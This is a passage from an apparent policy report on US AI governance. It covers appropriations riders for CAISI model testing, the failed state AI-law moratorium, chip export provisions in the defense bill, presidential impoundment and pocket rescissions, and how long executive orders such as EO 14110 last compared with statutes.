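| Reporting condition | CAISI must tell Congress which models it tested and which developers refused | Gives members evidence for hearings and puts pressure on companies that refuse |
| Report language | CAISI should give priority to tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons | Influences the office's plans, normally without legal force |

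The fiscal 2026 package already limits executive reorganizations by barring agencies from cutting more than 5 percent of a program's staff or funding without first going to Congress. This makes it harder for an administration to dismantle an office quietly, but an office as small as CAISI could still lose much of its ability to test models if a few experts left voluntarily.

Congress could also stop the testing with a rider. A single sentence barring NIST from spending money on frontier model evaluations would end most of CAISI's work for the year, even if every developer wanted to continue.

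None of these clauses would force a developer to give CAISI a model. Congress could put more pressure on developers by forbidding agencies from buying AI models from any company that refuses testing. A company that sells a lot to the government would probably comply, but one that doesn't want federal business could ignore the condition.

### Reconciliation and the moratorium on state AI laws

Republicans used reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster, to add roughly $150 billion for defense in the fiscal 2026 budget cycle, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

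The Byrd rule is the main limit on what a reconciliation bill may contain. It lets a senator object to a provision that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy effect. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

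In 2025, Republicans tried to use reconciliation to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed its version of the bill by one vote in May. It would have barred states for 10 years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models or automated decisions. The bill would also have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI, but the ban would have applied whether or not a state received any money. The ban would probably have failed the Byrd rule because its budgetary effect was small and indirect.

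Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on grants for expanding broadband access. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The parliamentarian allowed this after Republicans limited the condition to $500 million in new money, rather than the roughly $42 billion that Congress had already provided for the program. Opponents still worried that the wording would put a state's older grants at risk.

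Cruz's change made the moratorium easier to pass under Senate rules but much weaker, because a state could turn down the new money and keep its laws. A large state that cared strongly about regulating AI might well have done so, and developers who wanted one national policy would still have faced that state's rules.

The moratorium also lacked enough support among Republicans. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did several Republican senators. One of them, Marsha Blackburn, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on subjects such as child safety. She then withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

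That vote probably exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, since by then its supporters had little to gain from a recorded defeat. But the filibuster was not why the moratorium failed, since the measure needed only a simple majority and had already survived the parliamentarian's review.

Reconciliation is better suited to paying for AI than to regulating it. For fiscal 2027, the administration wants Congress to use reconciliation to pass a $350 billion defense package that includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. House appropriators called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", and Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request into the annual defense spending bill. If Congress doesn't pass the package before January, Democrats will decide whether it gets a vote.

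### Chip exports and the annual defense authorization

The National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy each year but provides no money. The House version for fiscal 2027 would authorize $1.15 trillion, but the Pentagon would need a separate appropriation to spend any of it. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for decades, so the act is one of the best opportunities to enact a law on AI.

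The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 wrote the limits on American investment in Chinese AI into statute. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) describes how the act also extended them to supercomputing and hypersonic systems and to countries including Russia and Iran. The administration must implement the changes within 450 days, or by mid-March 2027. The act authorized $150 million for this work, which appropriators still had to provide. But the duties fall on private investors, and a president cannot cancel them by order.

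Congress left a stricter chip provision out of that act. The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced AI chips before their makers sold them to China. Negotiators removed it after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support.

The fiscal 2027 bill also started without chip provisions. The House passed it 219–206 on July 22, 2026. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version over concerns about the bill's cost and military action involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Support for adding chip restrictions grew in November, when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew more attention to the company's dealings with China. Speaker Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed the idea.

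On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include three chip bills in the final text. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, attributed this to people familiar with the talks and described the contents:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell models to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries.
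- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply US controls to foreign companies.

As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill. The details could affect how long a ban would last. Lau and colleagues described a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act as a permanent ban, while Eastland described an 18-month minimum.

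The original AI OVERWATCH Act gave Congress 30 days to block certain licenses by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president could have vetoed that resolution. A statutory ban is stronger because Congress would not need another vote to stop each sale.

Even so, the ban may do little to constrain Trump unless he changes his mind about selling Blackwell chips to China. He has repeatedly supported keeping them out of the country. The H200 chips that he agreed to let Nvidia sell there are one generation older, so a ban starting at Blackwell would apparently leave decisions about those sales to the administration.

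Some opponents think Congress is about to repeat an old mistake. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former congressman recalls voting for a 1998 defense act that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that Chinese chipmakers will benefit in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

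The satellite example is a serious warning, but the Huawei figures are harder to interpret because they don't separate the effect of export controls from Beijing's effort to replace American chips for its own reasons. The argument's stronger point is that statutes are slow to correct. Congress did not let the president relax the satellite rule until the defense act for fiscal 2013.

### Lasting duties for AI developers

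An annual spending bill is a poor way to require developers to test frontier models. Riders usually apply only to the money in that year's bill, and they direct agencies rather than companies. A developer deciding whether to build a large testing team would not know whether Congress would renew the requirement the following autumn.

Congress can also attach an ordinary statute to a spending bill, and the statute stays in force after the year's money runs out. In 2024, Congress used a foreign aid package to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. A law requiring tests of AI models could pass the same way. But members would still have to agree on which models it covered and what happened to a developer that refused, and negotiators could remove it at the last moment, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

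Congress could also use a later spending bill to forbid NIST from spending any money to enforce a permanent testing law, while leaving the law itself unchanged.

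## How presidents withhold and redirect appropriated money

Congress can stop an agency's work by forbidding it to spend money. A president can do much the same through impoundment, an executive decision to delay or not spend money that Congress has appropriated. In the early 1970s, Richard Nixon impounded large sums for programs he opposed. States, organizations and individuals filed more than 60 lawsuits, and courts consistently rejected his claim that the Constitution let him ignore spending laws. Congress then passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

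### How the Act works

An agency normally obligates money first, which means committing it by signing a contract or awarding a grant, and pays the bills later. If it has not obligated its one-year money by September 30, the money expires.

The Act lets a president ask Congress to cancel money before then, which is called a rescission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the procedure in GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*:

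1. The president sends Congress a "special message" listing the amounts he wants to cancel.
2. Agencies can withhold that money for 45 days while Congress is in continuous session. Long recesses do not count toward the total.
3. Congress can pass a bill canceling some or all of the money. Senators cannot filibuster it.
4. If Congress does not pass the bill in time, agencies must make the money available again. The president cannot propose canceling it a second time.

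In 2018 the process worked as Congress intended. President Trump sent Congress a rescission message on May 8, the 45 days ended on June 22 without Congress enacting a rescission law, and the agencies confirmed to GAO that they had released the money, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2018).

A president can also defer spending, or delay it without canceling it. The law allows this to prepare for contingencies, to save money through efficiency, or where another law specifically permits it, but not because the president dislikes a program. A deferral cannot last beyond the end of the fiscal year.

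GAO reviews each special message and reports any impoundment that the president has not disclosed. If an agency still does not release the money, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can sue in federal court in Washington after a 25-day waiting period.

### The pocket rescission of August 2025

In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days Congress has to consider the request are over. If Congress does nothing, the agency loses the money instead of getting it back as it normally would.

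Trump used this tactic in 2025 to withhold about $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Aid groups were already suing over his earlier freeze on such spending.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 28 | The D.C. Circuit lifted part of an order requiring the government to release foreign aid. Trump sent his rescission request within hours. |
| September 3 | A district judge ordered the government to obligate about $10.5 billion in expiring aid, including $4 billion from Trump's request. |
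| September 9 | Chief Justice Roberts let the government keep withholding the $4 billion while the Supreme Court considered the case. |
| September 26 | The Supreme Court extended that permission. |
| September 30 | The fiscal year ended and the money expired. |
| October 12 | The earliest date on which the 45 days could have ended. |

The other $900 million was for the United Nations and other international organizations, and the lawsuit did not cover it, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court allows US to cancel $4 billion in foreign aid funds* (2025).

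GAO and OMB, the White House budget office, disagree about whether the Act allows pocket rescissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) sets out their arguments. Under the Act, money in a rescission request "shall be made available for obligation unless" Congress cancels it within 45 days. GAO argues that an agency cannot make expired money available, so it must release the money early enough to use it properly, even if the 45 days have not ended. It also argues that a pocket rescission lets a president undo part of a law without a vote. The Supreme Court refused to allow that in 1998, when it struck down a law that let the president cancel individual spending items.

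OMB replies that the Act lets the president withhold money for 45 days and makes no exception for money about to expire. Congress barred deferrals from running past the end of the fiscal year but put no such limit on rescission requests, and OMB concludes that the omission was deliberate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* also defends the practice, arguing that the president is only withholding the money temporarily while Congress considers his request.

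GAO's reading fits the wording better, because under OMB's a president can avoid the duty to release the money by waiting until late August to make a request. But OMB is right that the Act does not directly address late requests. GAO also acknowledges in *What Is a Pocket Rescission and Is It Legal* that its position has "evolved over time" since the 1970s. It reached its current view in 2018.

### What the Supreme Court decided

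In *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court let the government keep withholding the $4 billion while the case continued. The order was not "a final determination on the merits," and it did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. The majority thought the government had shown enough, at that early stage, to suggest that the Impoundment Control Act prevents private groups from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce spending laws. It also thought the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs outweighed the harm to the aid groups.

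Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. She pointed out that the Act begins by disclaiming any effect on "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment." A month earlier, the government had told the appeals court that private groups could sue to enforce spending laws. Kagan also noted that the order's effect was permanent because the money would expire within days.

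The aid groups kept litigating after the money expired, and the Justice Department's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) shows that the case was back before the district court in January 2026.

If the Court's preliminary view becomes final, GAO may be the only party able to sue over many impoundments. But GAO must wait 25 days before suing, which makes it poorly suited to stopping a pocket rescission. If that period had started when GAO reported on Trump's request on September 12, 2025, GAO could not have sued until October 7, a week after the money expired.

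GAO may also be reluctant to sue. It has had only an acting head in 2026, and Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said that an acting head "understandably is wary of suing" without direct approval from Congress. *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, from the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy, quotes her remark and also lists an October report that the White House had suggested OMB's deputy director as GAO's permanent head. The Senate must confirm any nominee, so Democrats will be able to block that choice from January 2027.

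### The second pocket rescission

On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump announced that he was again canceling appropriated money, this time about $810 million, mostly for services to refugees and unaccompanied migrant children. The House had already left Washington and was not due back until November. Four days later, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded that the president could not withhold the money past September 30.

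Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) describes lawsuits by a coalition of states, an association of education grantees and several housing groups. On September 30, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expiration of nearly $56 million in housing counseling grants. According to Hood-Nuño's *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (2026), she had not decided whether the cancellation was legal, but did not want the groups to lose the money permanently while she considered the case. A judge who acts before the deadline can therefore prevent a pocket rescission from succeeding just because the money expires before the court rules.

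The 2026 cases should be harder for the government to win. Most of the money was for domestic programs, so the government has less basis for claiming harm to foreign affairs. The government also told the Supreme Court in 2025 that private lawsuits would disrupt the process of dialogue the Act created between Congress and the president. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cuts, argues in *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* (October 7, 2026) that the timing of the new request undermines that claim, because Congress had almost no chance to respond. The center adds that no court has yet ruled for the administration on whether pocket rescissions are legal.

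The administration has signaled that it wants to challenge the law limiting impoundment, according to The Conference Board's *The Administration’s View on Impoundment*. If the Supreme Court held that the Constitution lets presidents refuse to spend appropriated money, Congress could not restore the limits by amending the law.

### Slowing money through apportionment

Before an agency can spend an appropriation, OMB must apportion it, dividing the money by time period, project or both. An official who spends more than the apportioned amount breaks the law. Apportionment keeps agencies from running out of money before the year ends. It also lets OMB slow a program by releasing its money in small installments or attaching conditions. OMB used new apportionments to withhold the money in both pocket rescissions.

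Slow apportionment can also make a pocket rescission possible, because a president can cancel only money that an agency has not yet obligated. Collins said the September 2026 request showed that OMB had intentionally withheld the money for months.

A delay can be legal, however. GAO distinguishes delays that arise from running a program, such as reviewing a contract, from delays meant to defeat the policy Congress chose. Officials rarely admit that they meant to defeat a policy, so GAO often has to infer their intent from how the money moved.

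Congress requires OMB to publish its apportionments, which would help auditors spot an illegal delay. A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that OMB was violating that requirement.

In March 2026, the journal Science reported that OMB was using apportionment to slow money to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic AI research. If the foundation could not obligate its money in time, Trump would get part of the cut that Congress had rejected two months earlier. Science described this as a fear, however, and slow spending in March does not prove there will be a shortfall in September.

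In August 2025, GAO found that the NIH had violated the Impoundment Control Act by canceling billions of dollars in research grants, as Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reports. The NIH then committed nearly all of its budget before the fiscal year ended, but it funded fewer new projects because it paid for several years of many grants up front.

A pocket rescission would not work against CAISI's research money, because that money does not expire. OMB could still apportion it too slowly for CAISI to hire the experts it needs to test frontier models. A university that loses a grant has a reason to sue, but it is hard to think of anyone outside the government who could sue because CAISI had too few staff.

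### Canceled grants and redirected programs

An agency can also cancel a grant after awarding it. This is not necessarily an impoundment, because the agency can award the same money to someone else for the same purpose. The cancellation becomes an impoundment if the agency then leaves the money unused without following the Act.

There is no official total for money canceled or withheld since January 2025, but several partial figures give a sense of scale:

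- GAO's audit of infrastructure and energy projects found that the Energy Department had canceled 155 projects worth $9.1 billion and let projects worth $19.6 billion continue.
- GAO's web page on the Act lists ten recent decisions. Six found a violation in whole or in part, including cases about NIH grants, the Head Start preschool program and disaster aid. Four found none.
- In October 2026, GAO concluded that the White House had illegally withheld more than $1 billion for education and health care research programs.
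- The Associated Press counted $177 billion in grants that the administration had cut or frozen. This is by far the largest figure, but it is a news organization's estimate, and agencies may later release frozen money.

The courts have divided these disputes by type of claim. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration cut hundreds of millions of dollars in NIH grants while litigation continued, treating many of the claims as contract disputes that belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can order the government to pay money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a research project.

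Researchers have had more success in court when they could show that an agency punished them for their views. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*, leaving in place an order that blocks grant cancellations under Trump's directives on diversity programs. According to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026), another appeals court lifted an order against the same directives, so the law still differs between regions.

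An administration can also keep a program's budget while changing who receives it. The housing department had typically awarded more than 100 grants to groups that investigate housing discrimination, but it planned to put $46 million of a $56 million fair housing appropriation into five grants, including $25 million for a law school. A judge blocked the plan in August 2026 because the department had not given a reasoned explanation for it, according to Raymond (2026), in *Judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*.

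### The government's stake in Intel

The Intel deal redirected money on a much larger scale. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for making computer chips in the United States. In November 2024, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion in grants for factories in four states, to be paid as the company met milestones. By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion.

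Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that taxpayers should get shares in return for money the Biden administration had planned to give away. On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to sell the government about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of its grants, and $3.2 billion came from an award for making secure military chips. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

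Commerce also dropped the project milestones attached to the factory grants, so Intel received the $5.7 billion sooner. The money still went to the company Commerce had chosen, so this was not an impoundment. But Congress had wanted to pay for finishing particular factories, and the government now owned part of Intel and had less power to make it finish them.

The legal case for the deal is plausible but untested. The CHIPS Act lets the commerce secretary provide grants, loans and loan guarantees, and enter into "other transactions" on terms he considers appropriate. Those transactions could include a purchase of shares. The Biden administration had already required companies with large awards to share unexpectedly high profits with the government, though Congress had not explicitly told it to.

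However, Congress has expressly authorized equity stakes when it wanted them. Its 2020 pandemic relief law let the Treasury take shares or similar interests in companies it rescued. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept Commerce's view that "other transactions" includes equity stakes. But Intel agreed to the deal and needed the money, so it has little reason to sue. As with the payments Trump sought from Nvidia's chip sales to China, the government made a financial arrangement with a company that depended on its decisions, without a new vote in Congress.

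### Is Congress losing its power over spending?

Critics worry most about how these practices affect negotiations. If the president can later cancel whatever the minority party won, that party has less reason to supply the votes a spending bill usually needs in the Senate. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* argues that appropriations would become "suggestions."

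A pocket rescission also makes it much harder for Congress to protect a program. Normally, a president needs majorities in both chambers to cancel money. With a pocket rescission, opponents of the cut may need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto and save the money.

*The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) explains that most spending disputes once stayed out of court because Congress could threaten to cut an agency's budget. That threat works less well when OMB controls the release of money, because an agency that wants to please its congressional committee may be unable to spend what OMB withholds.

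The two pocket rescissions total about $5.7 billion, or roughly 0.3 percent of what Congress provides in a single year's spending bills. The amount is still small, which is a fair reason to doubt that Congress has already lost control of the budget, but it is little guide to what a president could do if courts accepted the tactic.

Courts have also forced the administration to release some money or stopped it from withholding more. In March 2025 a judge blocked a broad freeze on federal funding, partly because the government had probably ignored the Act's procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Power Over Spending*. In the foreign aid case, the government said it would spend more than $6 billion of the $10.5 billion at issue. These cases limit the president, but a nonprofit may have to lay off staff long before a judge restores its grant.

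Defenders of the administration can also point to cuts that Congress approved. With the Rescissions Act of 2025, Trump became the first president since 1992 to get a rescission bill passed under the 1974 law. Congress cut about 11 times as much that way as Trump tried to cancel in September 2026, and nobody could challenge the cuts for lacking Congress's approval.

Presidents of both parties have withheld money while Congress considered their requests to cancel it. President Biden paused spending on Trump's border wall, and GAO found the delay legal. These examples show that impoundment is neither new nor always unlawful, but they are weaker support for pocket rescissions, which have been rare. Trump's in 2025 was the first in nearly 50 years, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

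The strongest reply is that Congress has allowed much of this. Republican leaders rejected Democratic proposals to keep the canceled foreign aid available for longer and to ban rescission requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year. In January 2026 the Senate also rejected a proposal to ban pocket rescissions permanently. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) supports many of Trump's cuts but blames Congress for never amending the Act. Cato's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* (2026) warns Republicans that a Democratic president could use pocket rescissions to cut funding for defense or immigration enforcement.

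Congress added dozens of provisions to its fiscal 2026 spending package to limit the administration's control over money. OMB said none of them had compromised its authority. Representative Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed requiring OMB to release money at least 90 days before it expires. Democrats could attach that rule to a spending bill. They would probably also need to specify that states and grant recipients can sue, because otherwise enforcement could still depend on GAO.

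## How long executive policy lasts compared with statute

A president can withhold money from a program that Congress created, but the statute stays in force. Executive orders are easier to end, though presidents have revoked only about a quarter of those signed since 1937. That record is a poor guide to frontier AI policy, where President Trump revoked the main order on his first day back in office.

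### Counting revoked orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. It treats an order as alive until a president revokes it. The usual equation is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}.$$

Here $h(t)$ is the rate at which presidents revoke orders that have survived to age $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is that rate under baseline conditions. The variable $x$ could be 1 when the sitting president and the president who issued the order belong to different parties, and 0 when they belong to the same party. A $\beta$ of 0.2 would mean that presidents revoke the other party's orders at a rate about 22 percent higher than their own party's.

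Thrower found that how long an executive order lasts depends on political conditions when the president signs it as well as later. Orders last longer when presidents sign them during conflict with Congress, which Thrower attributes to better drafting and wider agreement.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended it to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders and about 1,600 revocations. When they reran her models, most of her results were sensitive to the choice of control variables, which could turn an effect from positive to negative or make it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The most robust effect was that of disagreement between the president who signed an order and the sitting president.

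They therefore used a simpler test, whether a president revoked the order during the next full presidential term. On average, presidents revoked 11 percent of orders in that time. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the order was issued under unified government. Most orders survived the next term even under a president from the other party.

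### One order that revoked more than 360

In 1986, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12553, which revoked over 360 earlier orders. According to Lowande and Poznansky's supplement to *Executive Action that Lasts*, these made up about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data. Excluding the order lowers the share of orders that presidents have revoked from about 24 percent to 19 percent and weakens Thrower's main effects.

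The White House said the canceled orders were "obsolete or inactive." Newspapers covered the order because it set a record, but it changed very little policy. Much revocation is routine cleanup like this. Presidents of the signer's own party account for more than half of all revocations, and 29 percent of revoked orders were canceled by the president who signed them.

An order can also remain formally in force long after it has stopped having any practical effect. If a president told an agency to write a report in 1962 and the agency did so, nobody has any reason to revoke the order now. The three-quarters figure therefore overstates how much old executive policy is still in use. It also leaves out amendments. *Between Two Fires*, an undated manuscript on changes to executive orders, finds that presidents later altered half of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31 percent,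 amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, and some orders fall into more than one group.

Reversals have become much faster since those datasets ended. The same manuscript reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. Trump revoked 91 of Biden's in January and February 2025, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. Biden signed 162 orders, so Trump revoked more than half of them within six weeks.

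A single Trump order revoked 67 of the 91, which Lawfare calls the most extensive set of revocations ever issued in one order. A Reagan order canceled more than five times as many, but Trump's had far more effect on current policy. Counting memoranda, Trump's order rescinded 78 Biden directives, according to the text of a follow-up order in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). The first order also directed three White House advisers to list others to cancel.

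Older policies were not much safer. Trump also ended a policy on federal contractors that Lyndon Johnson had established in 1965. In January 2025 he also revoked Clinton's order on environmental justice, which Lowande and Poznansky had cited as one that survived two presidents who opposed it.

### Orders that a successor cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky think orders last longer when their results are hard to reverse. Biden paused construction of Trump's border wall in 2021, but miles of it are still standing. Stopping the work also meant canceling contracts and changing the government's position in lawsuits over land. Similarly, a president can stop new oil leases but cannot undo past extraction.

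They classified an order as having "immutable" outcomes if it did any of the following:

- released assets or people that the government could not easily recover, for example by selling land or declassifying records;
- physically moved or altered property;
- assigned property or personnel to a specific purpose, such as setting aside land for target practice.

About 41 percent of orders qualified. Presidents had revoked 21 percent of these and 30 percent of the rest. Party politics also seemed to matter mainly for the orders that were easier to undo, but the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to confirm this for changes in the president's party.

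The classification is rough because a keyword search of titles sorted 63 percent of the orders without anyone reading them. For example, it labeled sanctions that freeze foreign property "immutable," although a president can lift them. The researchers read the rest without knowing who had signed each order or when. In a test on 200 orders, the two agreed about 89 percent of the time.

Orders of this kind made up a majority until the early 1950s but have made up only about one in five since the Reagan administration. Most modern orders start a policy process or change how agencies operate, both of which a successor can easily stop. This is another reason to expect today's orders to be shorter-lived than the average order since 1937.

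### Policies that strengthen their supporters

*Persistent unilateral action* (Foster 2024) offers a different explanation for why some policies survive. Under Obama, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis markets that states had legalized. Trump's first attorney general formally rescinded that guidance in January 2018, but two years later there was no evident return to enforcement. By contrast, presidents have repeatedly reversed the "Mexico City policy" on foreign aid and abortion when the White House changed party.

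Foster argues that the cannabis policy helped create an industry that could defend it. In his formal model, two interest groups pressure Congress and the president. In the first stage, the president favors the policy and Congress opposes it. In the second, a new president and Congress both oppose it.

For example, suppose current policy is at 0, with higher numbers meaning more of what the supporters want. Congress prefers –1, and the president can legally move policy only as far as 0.5. The supporters have a strength of 2.5 and the opponents 2, so their lobbying moves Congress by the difference, from –1 to –0.5. Congress still won't pass the policy, so the president acts alone and moves policy to 0.5.

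The new president shares Congress's views. In the simplest version of the model, policy then ends up at

$$-1 + (2.5 - 2) + 2\beta(0.5) = \beta - 0.5,$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the policy strengthens its supporters and weakens its opponents. If $\beta$ is 0, policy falls to –0.5, below where it started. If $\beta$ is 1, it stays at 0.5, and at any higher value the supporters gain even more than the first president gave them.

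Supporters need a strength above 3.5 to get a statute in the first stage. Any group that strong can also defend the statute later, so legislation always lasts in the model. Foster calls this a selection effect. Statutes may outlast orders partly because the coalitions that settle for orders are weaker, and not only because statutes are harder to repeal.

The model helps explain the cannabis case, but a president cannot use it to predict which policies will create strong defenders. It also assumes that supporters usually gain from winning. If a law provokes a backlash instead, the coalition that passed it may be too weak to keep it. Because of the selection effect, an AI testing law passed in a brief panic after an accident could be less durable than the average statute.

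### Programs that Congress created

Statutory programs are not permanent either. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) tracked the domestic programs the federal government established from 1971 to 2003 and found that Congress frequently ended or restructured them, and often changed their funding substantially. These changes were most likely when the partisan makeup of Congress had shifted a great deal since the program began.

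Programs and executive orders therefore both become more vulnerable when the other party takes over, but their survival rates are not directly comparable. A program can end while the law that created it remains in force, and an order may cover something as minor as a pay table. Lowande and Poznansky noted in 2024 that researchers had not explicitly compared the durability of the two kinds of policy.

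The case for statutes rests more on how hard they are to repeal. The Congressional Research Service quotes Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, describing a 2008 order as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with." Presidents much more often have no choice but to live with a statute.

### The 448 days of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, on subjects from hiring AI experts to housing discrimination. Nearly all of the tasks bound only the government. The main exception used the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies.

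The order told the Commerce Department to require reports within 90 days. Developers had to describe their plans for training the most powerful models, how they protected the training process, and who held the model weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the duties applied to:

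- models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs;
- models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than $10^{23}$ operations;
- computing clusters in a single data center with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity above $10^{20}$ operations per second.

A cluster at the third threshold, running at full capacity, would take about 12 days to perform $10^{26}$ operations. No publicly known model had used that much computation when Biden signed the order. The lower threshold for biology reflected a concern that a much smaller specialized model could help someone design a dangerous organism.

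In January 2024, the White House said the Commerce Department had begun requiring companies to report. On September 11, the department proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter on training runs and computing clusters above the thresholds, then answer more detailed questions. It estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies. Trump took office 131 days after the proposal, before the department had finished the rule.

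Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the order's instructions to agencies but did not by itself cancel everything they had done under it. Three days later, he signed another order directing officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy.

Some of the work survived, but the duty to report to the federal government, the part developers were most likely to notice, did not. NIST had already published its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI, and the National Science Foundation kept running a pilot program that gives academic researchers access to computing power. The $10^{26}$ threshold also reappeared in the Diffusion Rule and in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

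### What has remained of federal AI policies

Counting from the first Trump administration, the record is more mixed than the fate of Biden's order suggests.

| Policy | Legal form | Start | End or change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on trustworthy AI in government | Executive order | December 3, 2020 | Biden left it in place | Principles for agencies and lists of how they use AI |
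| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Statute | January 1, 2021 | Its funding authorizations ended with fiscal 2025; the initiative itself expires after 10 years | Research coordination and NIST's work on AI risk; no duty on developers to test |
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | October 30, 2023 | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | Published guidance and some research programs |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | November 2023 | Commerce renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and changed its mission | The office and its testing by agreement |
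| AI-use memoranda | White House budget office guidance | March and September 2024 | New memoranda replaced them on April 3, 2025 | Chief AI officers, lists of AI uses and checks on high-impact systems |
| Reporting rule | Proposed agency rule | September 11, 2024 | Commerce never finished it | No binding duty |
| Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | January 2025 | Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, that it would rescind it | Older chip export controls |

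The AI Safety Institute had a weaker legal basis than Executive Order 14110, since no statute or presidential order created it by name. It outlasted the order because it had staff, relationships with developers and work that the new administration also wanted done. The Diffusion Rule had the strongest legal form of any Biden policy in the table, but Commerce stopped enforcing it within four months.

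A statute can preserve part of an executive policy, as it did with the AI-use memoranda. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the White House budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and a 2022 law requires agencies to list their AI systems. Trump's officials could rewrite the guidance, but they could not legally abandon it altogether. Their version kept the requirement that agencies test high-impact systems before using them, but dropped much of Biden's emphasis on discrimination.

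The episode also shows how little a statutory deadline can achieve. Congress gave the budget office 270 days, until September 2021, to issue the first guidance. The office published it in March 2024, about two and a half years late, even though the president supported the policy.

The National AI Initiative Act has lasted partly because it places few requirements on anyone outside government. It also had support from both parties. Congress passed it as part of a defense bill that Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons, and both chambers voted to override him.

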